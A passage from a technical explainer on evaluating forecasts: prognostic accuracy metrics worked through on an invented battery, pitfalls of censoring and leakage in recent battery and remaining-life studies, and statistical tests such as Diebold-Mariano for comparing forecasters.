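The prognostic horizon is the time left before failure when the forecasts first become accurate enough. The tester chooses a tolerance α as a share of the true end of life, and finds the earliest cutoff at which the error is within it:

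$$\text{PH} = t_E - \min\{t : |\hat{r}(t)-r(t)| \le \alpha\, t_E\}$$

A longer prognostic horizon gives the owner more time to act. With α = 0.1, the tolerance for the invented battery is 92 cycles either way, so a forecast is within tolerance if it puts end of life between 825 and 1,008 cycles. The three-reading line first forecasts an end of life in that range at 800 cycles, so its prognostic horizon is 917 − 800 = 117 cycles. The line through all the readings never does, and even at 900 cycles it puts end of life at 1,157.

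Whether 117 cycles is enough depends on the decision. Saxena and colleagues define an "end of useful predictions", after which there is no time left to act. If a replacement battery takes 200 cycles to arrive, that point is 717 cycles. The last useful forecast, made at 700, predicts failure 190 cycles too late. An owner who orders once the forecast remaining life drops to 200 cycles or less will order at 800 and receive the new battery at 1,000, 83 cycles after the old one fails.

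The band has the same width at every cutoff, so it becomes very lenient near the end. At 900 cycles, the battery has 17 cycles left, but a forecast of 100 would still fall within the band. A rule that ignores the readings and always predicts 100 more cycles also has a prognostic horizon of 117, because its forecasts from 800 and 900 cycles fall within the band and its earlier ones don't.

It also ignores what happens after the first accurate forecast. Suppose a method's forecasts from the four cutoffs are 1,100, 900, 1,050 and 950. They enter the band at 600 cycles, leave it at 700 and enter it again at 800. By the definition above, the prognostic horizon is 317 cycles, although an owner who relied on the forecast at 700 would have expected the battery to last 133 cycles longer than it did. Saxena and colleagues suggest a more cautious version that counts from the latest entry, which gives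 117 cycles. Another option is to keep the original definition and use the other measures to detect the problem.

They also recommend finding out why the forecasts left the band. The model may have missed a normal change in the unit's behavior or responded slowly to a change in how people were using the unit. The forecasts may also have left the band by chance, which the tester can check by repeating the test on more units. Forecasts often leave the band just before failure, when wear is fastest and hardest to model. This matters little if it happens after the end of useful predictions.

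### Alpha-lambda accuracy

The second measure uses a tolerance that narrows as the unit approaches failure. The tester picks a point λ of the way from the first forecast, at *t*_P, to the end of life:

$$t_\lambda = t_P + \lambda\,(t_E - t_P)$$

The forecast passes if it is within a share α of the true remaining life at that point:

$$(1-\alpha)\,r(t_\lambda) \le \hat{r}(t_\lambda) \le (1+\alpha)\,r(t_\lambda)$$

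If the first forecast is at 500 cycles and λ is 0.5, the test falls at 708 cycles, nearest the cutoff at 700. The battery then has 217 cycles left, so with α = 0.2 a forecast must be between 173 and 260 to pass. The three-reading line forecasts 407 and fails. It also fails at 800 cycles, where it forecasts 176 and the upper limit is 140. That forecast, which gave the line its prognostic horizon of 117 cycles, overstated the remaining life by half.

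The result is only a pass or a fail at one cutoff. A forecast that falls one cycle outside the tolerance fails just like one that falls a thousand cycles outside. A method can also pass halfway through life and fail at every other cutoff, so it helps to report the result at several values of λ. Early in life, the tolerance is wide in absolute terms, so a forecast that passes at λ = 0.1 may still be too imprecise for planning.

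### Relative accuracy

The third measure replaces the pass or fail with a number:

$$\text{RA}(t) = 1 - \frac{|r(t)-\hat{r}(t)|}{r(t)}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. The table includes the cutoff at 900 cycles, where the three-reading line predicts end of life at cycle 926, only 9 cycles too late.

| Cutoff (cycles) | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three readings | −1.60 | −0.77 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
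| All readings | −1.60 | −1.86 | −2.02 | −2.63 | −13.4 |

The full-history line's relative accuracy gets worse at every cutoff, even though its error in cycles keeps shrinking, because the remaining life shrinks faster. The three-reading line's score also drops slightly at 900 cycles, because a miss of 9 cycles is more than half of the 17 that remain. A score this close to failure may be of no practical interest, yet it could dominate an average that includes it.

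Saxena and colleagues give the range of relative accuracy as 0 to 1. They note that errors above 100% make it negative, but say such forecasts would already have failed the earlier tests. However, a method can pass the first test late in life and still have negative scores at earlier cutoffs, as the three-reading line does.

The measure can also penalize late forecasts far more than early ones. Predicted remaining life can't be negative, so a forecast that is too early never scores below 0, but one that is too late can score far below 0. A rule that always predicts immediate failure scores 0 and beats the full-history line at every cutoff. Some asymmetry may be welcome because late forecasts are usually more dangerous, but the tester should choose it deliberately.

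Saxena and colleagues summarize accuracy over a whole life with cumulative relative accuracy, a weighted average of the scores at successive cutoffs. They suggest giving more weight to cutoffs near failure. The three-reading line's average from 500 to 800 cycles is −0.44 with equal weights and 0.49 with all the weight on 800. The weights therefore need as much justification as the choice of cutoffs.

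### Convergence

The fourth measure is meant to show how quickly forecasts improve. The tester plots an error measure *M* against the cutoff, finds the center of the area under the curve, and calculates its distance from the point on the time axis where forecasting began:

$$C = \sqrt{(x_c-t_P)^2+y_c^2}$$

The coordinates of the center are

$$x_c = \frac{\sum (t_{i+1}^2-t_i^2)M_i}{2\sum (t_{i+1}-t_i)M_i}, \qquad y_c = \frac{\sum (t_{i+1}-t_i)M_i^2}{2\sum (t_{i+1}-t_i)M_i}$$

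where *M*ᵢ is the error at cutoff *t*ᵢ. A smaller distance means faster convergence. If most of the error comes early and then disappears, the center lies close to the start.

The table applies this to the end-of-life errors from 500 to 800 cycles, with the last error extended to 900. It also includes a hypothetical method that is always 90 cycles off and so doesn't converge.

| Method | *C*, error in cycles | *C*, error as a share of true end of life |
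|---|---|---|
| Last three readings | 418 | 109 |
| All readings | 455 | 164 |
| Always 90 cycles off | 205 | 200 |

The measure adds a distance in time to a distance in the error's units, so changing those units can reverse the ranking. When errors are measured in cycles, the method that never improves scores best because its errors are small from the start. That method comes last when the same errors are expressed as a share of end of life, because they then hardly affect the vertical coordinate.

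Saxena and colleagues intend the tester to calculate convergence only for methods that have passed the earlier tests and improve with time. With α = 0.2, the alpha-lambda test would reject the hypothetical method at all four cutoffs. They recommend basing all four measures on a plot of forecast against true remaining life. The plot shows how large the errors are and how they change, and it requires no choice of units.

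### Forecasts with a range of dates

A small error in one reading can move the predicted crossing a long way. If the reading at 500 cycles were 1 point lower, the three-reading line would put end of life at 1,444 cycles instead of 2,000; if it were 1 point higher, at 3,667. The same errors in the reading at 800 cycles would give forecasts of 933 and 1,033 cycles.

The possible dates are therefore spread unevenly around the central forecast, especially early in life. Saxena and colleagues recommend summarizing these lopsided forecasts by their median and quartiles, since the mean and standard deviation suit only a symmetrical bell curve. For the tests above, they also count a forecast as within the tolerance only if it assigns a probability of at least β to dates inside the band, so a central value that falls there by luck isn't enough. The band can be wider on the early side, since replacing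 a battery too soon usually costs less than letting it fail.

The spread of a forecast can change the decision even if the central estimate doesn't. In *Prognostic Performance Metrics*, Goebel, Saxena and colleagues give the example of a machine with an estimated five hours left. The operator has to act at once if that estimate could be off by five hours, but has time to plan if it could be off by only one.

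### Failures that nobody gets to see

All four measures require the true end of life, and maintenance often prevents the tester from learning it. If an airline overhauls an engine because a forecast predicted failure, nobody finds out when it would have failed. The overhaul also extends the engine's life, so the tester can't use its eventual failure to score the original forecast. Goebel and colleagues call this the "paradox of prognostics".

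Laboratories avoid this problem by running units until they fail, but this is expensive. Saxena and colleagues also point out that engineers often have to take a machine apart repeatedly to measure its damage, and that each reassembly can change when the machine fails. An early forecast may then be wrong for reasons unrelated to the forecasting method.

Most real collections also include units that are still working when the records end, which statisticians call right-censored. Suppose ten batteries fail at 600, 700, 800 and so on up to 1,500 cycles, but the records stop at 1,000. The five that have failed by then lasted 800 cycles on average, while the average for all ten is 1,050. A model trained on only the failures will tend to predict failure too early, and a test on only the failures will not reveal this, because it leaves out the long-lived batteries too.

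A working battery still provides some information, since its end of life must be later than its current age. If a forecast put failure at 900 cycles and the battery is still working at 1,000, the forecast was at least 100 cycles too early. But a forecast of 1,200 can't be scored yet. Counting only the errors that are already certain would favor methods that predict failure too late. One way to avoid this bias is to forecast whether the battery will fail within a fixed horizon, such as the next 200 cycles. The records can be used to score this forecast at every cutoff up to 800 cycles, for every battery still working at the cutoff.

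Incomplete records are also less useful for training, by an amount that depends on the shape of the wear curve. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates this loss for records that all stop at the same share of life. If wear accelerates as it does in a bearing, the first half of life contains only about 3% of the information in a full record, so a model would need at least 32 times as many half-records to do as well. If the records cover the first 60% of life, it would need at least 13 times as many. For an exponential wear curve, however, the first 60% contains 96% of the information.

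### Records too recent to judge

A related problem arises when units enter service at different times. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) measures it by the share of records that are too close to the end of the data for their outcome to be known. If *D*ᵢ is the date of record *i*, τ is the end of the data and *n* is the forecast horizon, the share is

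$$\rho(n) = \frac{\text{number of records with } D_i > \tau-n}{\text{number of records with } D_i \le \tau}$$

Suppose two batteries enter service every month for 50 months, and the model has to predict whether each will fail within ten months of entering service. The 20 newest of the 100 batteries have not yet been in service for ten months. If the tester labels those still working as survivors, the model can learn that a recent start date means a healthy battery. It will then appear accurate on test records with the same faulty labels.

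Removing the date from the inputs may not stop the forecasting model from using it, because other inputs, such as a software version, can reveal the date. The study suggests training a separate model to guess the date from the remaining inputs. If that model succeeds, the forecasting model could be using the date too.

In a rolling-origin test, τ is the training cutoff, so the tester must repeat the check at every cutoff. For a ten-month question, the simplest remedy is to leave out every battery that entered service in the ten months before the cutoff, whether or not it has failed. Leaving out only those still working would make failure look too common.

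### Late cutoffs and long-lived units

As the cutoff moves to later ages, short-lived units drop out of the test, so the average error can fall even if the method forecasts no better. Suppose we add a second battery that loses 1 point per 100 cycles all its life and fails at 2,000 cycles. The three-reading line forecasts this battery perfectly. At cutoffs from 600 to 800 cycles, the average error 200 cycles ahead is 2.1 points, halfway between 4.2 for the first battery and 0 for the second. From 900 cycles on, the first battery has no reading 200 cycles later, so only the second remains and the average falls to 0.

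In *A Hybrid State Space-Attention Architecture for Forecasting the Trajectories of Battery Degradation*, Patel, Rao and Ayhan (2026) compared measured and predicted fade curves for lithium-ion cells, scaling each cell's age by its predicted lifetime. Beyond about 45% of that lifetime, fewer than half of the cells still had data, and the measured median came only from the slower-fading ones. Patel and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the later part of the curve.

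Printing the number of units next to each average reveals the problem. The tester can also follow the same units across cutoffs, or report short-lived and long-lived units separately.

### Splitting by unit and by time

Many remaining-life models train on short windows of consecutive readings. Two 30-cycle windows that start one cycle apart share 29 cycles. If the tester cuts a record into overlapping windows and then splits them at random between the training and test sets, near-copies of the test windows end up in the training data. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) identifies this order of steps as a common source of leakage. The tester can avoid it by splitting the units first and then cutting the windows, so that each unit is entirely in one set.

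Splitting by unit may still not be enough if units fail together. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how long a line of code will last before a programmer removes it. The study scored its models by concordance, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. When it assigned whole files to training or testing, the score within projects was 0.71, but when it trained on earlier lines and tested on later ones, the score was 0.61.

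Programmers often delete many lines at once, across several files. The 100 largest deletions removed 44% of the lines that were written in one half-year and deleted within a year. A split by file could put some lines from a deletion in the training data and others in the test data. Scores on the forward test also varied from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoffs, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. With only one cutoff, the model could have looked nearly useless or slightly better than the leaky split by file suggested.

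Battery cells that share a charging routine or a test chamber may age in similar ways. Patel and colleagues therefore hold out whole ageing conditions, so the model is tested only on cells aged under conditions absent from its training data. This is a harder test than holding out single cells. A manufacturer introducing a new charging routine needs to know how well the model performs on unseen conditions, but one making more of the same product may not.

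A test of forecasts for new batteries needs a moving cutoff as well as held-out batteries, because holding out batteries doesn't put the data in time order.

### Cutoffs that require hindsight

Nobody can place a cutoff at 90% of a battery's life until the battery has failed, and a model given that percentage can calculate the end of life from it.

The same information can enter through data preparation. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) adjusts each jet engine's sensor readings for operating conditions, using a regression fitted to the first fifth of that engine's life. As acknowledged in the paper, the length of this window would be unknown in service. A test that overwrites later sensor readings but keeps the window fixed would miss the problem, because the regression doesn't use those readings. A window of a fixed number of cycles would avoid it.

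Features taken from the finished curve also introduce hindsight. Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, found a correlation of 0.84 between the position of the knee and the end of life. They located the knee on complete records, and they say that models using such features give an upper bound on performance, not practical forecasts.

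For their actual forecasts, they used only the first 5, 10 or 20 cycles of each cell and tested on separate cells. The typical error of their best model fell from 1.68 to 1.25 cycles as the input grew. However, their "cycles" are steps on a common scale they built to combine several datasets, and the average cell in their main dataset lasted only 14.6 of these steps. If the inputs use the same scale, 10 cycles cover about two thirds of an average life and 20 cycles extend past its end, so these would not be early forecasts in the usual sense.

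### Cutoffs in recent battery studies

Three battery studies from 2026 placed their cutoffs in very different ways, so their error figures are not comparable.

Patel and colleagues gave their model the first 100 cycles of each cell and had it forecast the rest of the capacity curve, up to 5,000 cycles. A manufacturer could use such a forecast to judge a new cell without months of testing. The inputs included voltage and current curves, which can show signs of wear before capacity does. On lithium-ion cells, the model's average capacity error was 2.25%, the lowest of the four models compared.

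The end-of-life forecasts were less accurate and mostly too late, with the largest errors for short-lived cells. Lithium-ion cells that failed within about 300 cycles were predicted to last roughly 400 to 1,000, while the forecasts for the longest-lived cells were close. In a separate evaluation, Patel and colleagues corrected only the predicted lifetime and kept the shape of the curve. This reduced the lithium-ion capacity error from 2.31% to 1.02%, so more than half of the error came from the timing of the fade.

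A cutoff at 100 cycles is also a third of the way through a 300-cycle life but only 2% of the way through a 5,000-cycle one. Since each cell has only one cutoff, the test can't show whether forecasts improve as the cell ages. Some records were too short to test the forecasts much. In two of the twelve sodium-ion folds, the data ended when the cells had barely degraded. The records of one group of industrial cells ended at 99 or 100 cycles, and Patel and colleagues made no claim about that group.

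In *Real-Time State-of-Health Estimation and Online Degradation Prognosis from Partial Battery Discharge*, Ispizua, Gil-López and colleagues (2026) object to forecasts made only from early data because they assume the early pattern of wear will continue. They instead update the predicted end of life as each measurement arrives. The invented battery supports their objection if capacity is the only input, since its capacity shows no sign of the knee in the first 500 cycles.

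Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *PiDDM*, trained models on the first 90% of the lives of 43 batteries and tested them on 12 others. Their model, which combines a neural network with equations for battery wear, had an average capacity error of 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.46 for an ordinary neural network. The ordinary network was more accurate under one of the six charging and discharging routines. When trained on complete lives, the models had errors of 0.61 and 1.14 points, respectively.

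This design tests how accurately a model predicts at levels of wear beyond those in its training data, but not how well it forecasts from a cutoff. For every cycle, including those in the last tenth of life, the model receives measurements from that cycle's charging, which wouldn't be available in advance. The test batteries' records also cover their whole lives, so the reported averages may include many easier cycles from before the last tenth.

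*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* comes closest to a rolling-origin test. For three of the 14 test cells, the study plots forecasts of the next 80 cycles from 20 evenly spaced starting points. The horizon is fixed, so errors from different ages are comparable. Over all 14 cells, the main model's average error grew from 0.67 points at 5 cycles ahead to 1.09 at 50. But forecasts of 80 cycles can't show how well the model predicts end of life long before it happens, when the owner still has time to plan.

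The number of scorable points also varies widely between cells. The shortest-lived test cell lasted 169 cycles and had 59 scorable points, while the longest-lived lasted 1,835 cycles and had 1,725. Twenty evenly spaced starting points are about 3 cycles apart on the short-lived cell, but would be about 90 apart on the long-lived one. Consecutive 80-cycle forecasts for the short-lived cell therefore overlap almost completely and provide much less independent evidence.

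| Cutoffs | What the results can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 100 cycles (Patel and colleagues) | How well early data predict the rest of life | Whether forecasts improve with age |
| At 90% of each training life (Chen and colleagues) | How well a model handles more wear than it trained on | How accurate a forecast from that point would be |
| 20 evenly spaced starts per plotted cell (*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*) | Accuracy up to 80 cycles ahead at different ages | Accuracy of end-of-life forecasts made long before failure |

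The 169-cycle cell was also the most unusual in the test. It fell to 90% of its original capacity at cycle 100, whereas the fastest-fading training cell took 214 cycles. Since each forecast needs 80 later cycles for scoring, the last usable starting point was about cycle 89. The test therefore leaves out forecasts starting after this cell had fallen to 90%, which would have been the most useful ones for judging how the model handles a battery close to failure.

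## Judging whether one forecaster is better than another

When forecasting the invented battery 200 cycles ahead, the three-reading line missed by 2.75 points on average and the full-history line by 4.6. This 1.8-point gap comes from only six cutoffs and might shrink or change sign with other cutoffs or another battery, so the tester needs to know how much it could vary by chance. That depends on how much independent evidence the cutoffs provide, which is usually much less than the same number of independent tests would provide.

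### Why fifty cutoffs are not fifty trials

Suppose a tester makes a 12-month-ahead persistence forecast of a random walk every month for 50 months. Each error is the sum of the 12 monthly changes after the cutoff, and neighboring cutoffs share 11 of those changes, so if one forecast is far too high, the next probably is too. The average of the 50 errors is therefore only about as precise as an average of four or five independent errors. Moving the cutoff 12 months at a time would remove the overlap, but only five cutoffs would fit in the same 50 months.

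Errors from different cutoffs are also correlated because the forecasts share training data. If the technician misreads the battery's capacity at 0 cycles, the mistake affects the full-history line at every later cutoff, even when cutoffs are so far apart that their forecasts share no target dates.

Adding more series helps only if they don't all respond to the same events. If fifty batteries share a room and a hot summer speeds up their wear, all fifty forecasts will be too high for the same reason.

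### The Diebold-Mariano test

Some of this shared bad luck cancels out when two methods forecast the same targets, since a hot summer hurts both. The usual test therefore works with the difference between their losses at each cutoff. A loss is a penalty for an error, such as its absolute value or its square. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two methods' errors and *L* is the loss, the loss difference at cutoff *t* is

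$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$$

The table gives the differences in absolute error for the battery forecasts 200 cycles ahead. A positive value means the second method did better.

| Cutoff (cycles) | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history line minus three-reading line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Rule of thumb minus three-reading line | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

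In 1995 Diebold and Mariano proposed dividing the mean difference by an estimate of its own uncertainty. With *n* cutoffs and forecasts *h* steps ahead, the statistic is

$$DM = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences and γ̂ⱼ is their autocovariance at lag *j*, which measures how strongly differences *j* cutoffs apart move together:

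$$\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

The sum stops at *h* − 1 because the errors of an ideal forecast *h* steps ahead are correlated only when their forecast periods overlap. The errors of real forecasts can stay correlated beyond that overlap, and the formula then understates the uncertainty. If the two methods are equally accurate and there are many cutoffs, the statistic falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

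For the two lines, the variance of the differences is 5.51 and the autocovariance at lag 1 is 2.44. The estimate ω̂² is therefore 5.51 + 2 × 2.44 = 10.39, and

$$DM = \sqrt{6}\times\frac{1.83}{\sqrt{10.39}} \approx 1.39$$

Without the allowance for autocorrelation it would have been 1.92, close to the usual limit.

The test also assumes that the differences vary around a constant average. Here they grow from 0 to 6.2 points as the battery ages, so the calculation illustrates the test but isn't a valid comparison of the two lines.

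A related test checks whether a weighted average of two forecasts can be more accurate than the first alone. If it can't, the first "encompasses" the second. In the battery example, giving the rule of thumb any positive weight alongside the three-reading line would increase the mean squared error, so the line encompasses the rule of thumb.

### A correction for few cutoffs

With few cutoffs, the original test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by

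$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and comparing the result with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which sets a higher bar than the normal distribution. For the battery, *n* is 6 and *h* is 2, so the multiplier is 0.75. The statistic falls to 1.04, while the limit rises to 2.57.

The next table applies the correction to 24 monthly cutoffs, about as many as Monahan and da Silva had at each air-quality station. The last column gives the uncorrected statistic needed for significance at the 5% level.

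| Horizon (months) | Multiplier | Uncorrected statistic needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 2.68 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 3.98 |

The correction hardly changes the statistic for forecasts one month ahead, but nearly halves it for forecasts 12 months ahead, because two years of monthly cutoffs contain little independent evidence about forecasts that far ahead.

Sometimes the tester can't calculate the test statistic at all, because it requires the square root of ω̂², which can be negative. Suppose the loss differences two steps ahead at six cutoffs are 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1. The second method has the lower loss at every cutoff, but the variance is 1 and the autocovariance at lag 1 is −0.83, so ω̂² is −0.67.

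Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. For forecasts six steps ahead, it was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight. They list several published studies that used the test with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six steps or more.

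Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically finds one method better. When negative estimates are common, this produces many false findings. Treating every such case as "no difference" avoids these but misses real differences. In the 2017 simulations, a test by Coroneo and Iacone was the best choice for forecasts several steps ahead. Its variance estimate can't be negative.

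### A better model or better forecasts

One forecaster can be better than another in two senses, which *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) calls population-level and finite-sample predictive ability. Population-level predictive ability is how well a model would forecast if its true parameters were known, and a scientist may want to compare models this way. Finite-sample predictive ability is how well a procedure forecasts with parameters estimated from the data at hand, which is the comparison the battery's owner wants.

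A simple example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a series changes each month by an average of μ plus noise with variance σ². One method assumes that μ is zero, and the other estimates it from the last *R* changes. Their expected squared errors one month ahead are

$$\sigma^2+\mu^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

If μ is not zero, the second model is better in the population. In practice, it forecasts better only if μ² is greater than σ²/*R*. With σ = 1 and μ = 0.15, it needs at least 45 observations. With fewer, the noise in its estimate adds more error than wrongly assuming that μ is zero.

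The training window affects what the test measures. With a fixed-length window of 30 observations, the simple method has the lower expected error at every cutoff, and more cutoffs give a more precise estimate of its advantage. With an expanding window that starts at 30, the simple method is better up to 44 observations and worse after that, so the average over the whole test mixes the two periods.

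Giacomini and White (2006) based their test of the second question on this property of fixed-length windows. As Clark and McCracken explain, the window must stay short while the number of forecasts grows, so that estimation error never disappears. The tester can then use the ordinary statistic with normal critical values for almost any pair of methods. But the argument doesn't cover expanding windows, and in 2010 there was little evidence on how short the window had to be relative to the number of forecasts.

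The first question is harder to answer when the models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other, as in the example. If μ is zero and both models use its true value, they make identical forecasts, so every loss difference is zero and so is the variance in the denominator of the test. In practice, the larger model has to estimate μ, so when μ is zero it does slightly worse on average. The usual limits therefore make it hard to show that a larger model is better, even when its extra predictor is useful.

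Clark and McCracken's remedy is to simulate what the test would show if the extra predictors were worthless:

1. Fit both models to the whole series, keeping the small model's fitted values and the large model's residuals.
2. Create an artificial series by adding randomly altered residuals to those fitted values, so that the small model is true by construction.
3. Repeat the whole out-of-sample comparison on the artificial series and record the statistic.
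4. Do this many times, and call the larger model better only if the real statistic exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

They also developed a version for the second question that allows expanding windows, but only for nested linear models.

Estimation error can matter for models that aren't nested, too. West showed in 1996 how to include it in the variance. The tester can ignore this error if the scoring period is short relative to the training period, or if both models are fitted by least squares and scored by squared error. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic so that the tester doesn't have to check first whether two models with some predictors in common would make the same forecasts.

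### Trying many splits and windows

All these tests assume that the tester fixed the design before seeing the results. Someone who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false finding. Tests on the same series with different starting dates or training windows share most of their data, so the increase is smaller, but in the calculation by Hansen and Timmermann described in the second section, searching over starting dates still tripled the rate of false findings, to about 15%.

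That figure is for one extra predictor, and the problem gets worse with more. In a later paper, *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) say that searching across starting dates can more than quadruple the 5% rate of false findings. In the earlier paper, they propose taking the smallest *p*-value from all the starting dates and holding it to a stricter standard. That *p*-value may have to be below 1% to keep false findings at 5%. They also found that the test is best at detecting real differences when scoring starts early, which leaves the longest scoring period.

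Researchers face the same temptation when they choose the length of the training window. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists exchange-rate studies that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and others that used 42, 45, 59 and 104 quarters. Most published results cover only one window length, and readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

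An honest researcher who tries only one window has the opposite problem. If a model forecasts well for only part of the record, a window that is too long or too short may miss it. Rossi and Inoue therefore calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range and summarize the results in one of two ways:

$$\max_R |DM(R)| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_R |DM(R)|$$

where *m* is the number of window lengths. The maximum imitates a researcher who reports only the most favorable window, and the average gives every window equal weight. Each has its own critical values, which already allow for the search. To stop researchers from searching over the range itself, Rossi and Inoue recommend always using windows from 15% to 85% of the sample.

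When they applied these tests to exchange rates, they found much stronger evidence than earlier studies had that economic models beat a random walk. In several cases the improvement appeared with short windows, which they think may be because exchange-rate models are unstable. Openly searching across window sizes, with critical values that account for the search, can reveal forecasting ability that a test using a single arbitrary window would miss.

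A tester who compares many methods with one benchmark faces a similar problem, because one of them may beat it by luck. White's "reality check" (2000) and Hansen's refinement of it (2005) test whether the best method's lead is larger than chance would produce when that many methods are tried. Both tests are meant for models that aren't nested.

### When the better method changes over time

An average can also hide a change in which forecaster is better. In the table of loss differences, the rule of thumb does better than the three-reading line at 500 and 600 cycles, and the line does better at 300, 700 and 800. Averages over three neighboring cutoffs are 0, −1.1, −0.8 and +0.8 points, so the rule is better in the middle of the battery's life and the line is better at the end.

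The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi published in 2010, looks for such changes. It moves a window of τ cutoffs through the loss differences and finds the place where their scaled sum is furthest from zero:

$$M_\tau = \max_j \left|\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{\tau}}\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+\tau} d_t\right|$$

This window determines which forecasts are averaged and is separate from the training window. The test uses the most extreme of many averages, so its critical values must be higher than those for a single average. Plotting all the averages against time also shows when each method performed better.

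In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) point out two weaknesses. The test assumes that τ is a fixed share of the whole sample, so averaging can hide a short episode. Its critical values can also be wrong if the forecasters estimated their parameters or if the variability of the differences changes over time.

Their version uses much shorter windows. For 2,000 forecasts, their rule of thumb gives a window of 41. In a simulation with 2,000 forecasts, one method was better for about 20 forecasts and the other was better for the next 20, with no difference the rest of the time. The new test had much more power to detect this episode than fluctuation tests whose windows covered a larger share of the sample, which had little.

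Short windows also deal with estimation error, which West showed stops mattering when the scoring period is short relative to the training period. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the forecasters built their models. But short windows make it harder to detect a small, steady advantage, for which the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is better. The basic short-window test also requires the differences between the forecasters' scores to be equally variable throughout, though Demetrescu and colleagues provide an adjusted version for when they aren't.

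The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects predictions about the US economy from experts whose methods are mostly unknown. When the test was applied to the survey, the experts beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions and did about as well as those forecasts in calm times. Recessions are short, so tests based on the average over the whole period often miss this advantage.

The battery's six cutoffs provide far too little data for any of these tests. The battery's age is also known in advance, so a tester with many batteries can compare the methods at each stage of life.

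### Pooling errors from many customers

Another way to get more evidence is to pool errors from many series. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows how much this can change a result. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and used its monthly sales to 1,887 customers. They compared other methods with a baseline, the company's own method, which takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. The forecasts looked up to six months ahead, first for the market total and then for each customer.

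| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Cutoffs | 22 | 8 |
| Errors pooled in the test | 126 | 66,068 |
| Rank of the baseline | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse | 10 | 4 |

Islam and Mohammed conclude that the number of errors pooled determines the result of the Diebold-Mariano test, but the two columns also differ in what the methods had to forecast. In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that suits the baseline.

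The ranks suggest that this change of unit matters most. The baseline's rank, which doesn't depend on statistical significance, fell sharply. It still fell from second to seventeenth when Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and the same eight cutoffs for both comparisons. For the market total, only one method had a lower average error than the baseline, so a larger sample is very unlikely to have shown that 19 were better. The sample of 126 errors was also large enough to show that ten methods were worse.

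To isolate the effect of sample size, the tester has to keep the unit fixed and change the number of series. Islam and Mohammed did this with the M5 sales data from Walmart. For individual products in individual stores, the baseline came last of seven methods, and all six others were significantly better. When they drew random samples of 304 series from the original 30,000 or so, the baseline still came last every time, but the number of significantly better methods varied from three to six. The smaller samples were therefore sometimes too small to detect real differences.

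They also ran the test on 304 Australian tourism series, which are much smoother than product sales. The baseline was last again, but only one method was significantly better than it. The result depended on the kind of data, even with the same number of series.

The 66,068 errors are far from independent, because they fall in only 25 calendar months and a change in demand can affect thousands of customers at once. When Islam and Mohammed averaged the loss differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages, all 19 methods remained significantly better.

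Islam and Mohammed also checked the effect of dependence between cutoffs. Each customer appears at up to eight cutoffs, and a customer who is hard to forecast at one is probably hard to forecast at the next. Their test ranks all the methods for each customer and cutoff, and calculates how far apart two average ranks must be to count as different. The required gap was 0.37 places with all the cutoffs and 0.92 with one randomly chosen cutoff per customer. The order of the methods hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.98 over twenty random draws.

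The wider limit changes some conclusions. For example, the baseline's average rank was 0.67 places better than the "seasonal trend" method's, which counts as a difference under the first limit but not the second. Even the second limit may be too narrow, because using one cutoff per customer doesn't remove shocks that affect many customers in the same month.

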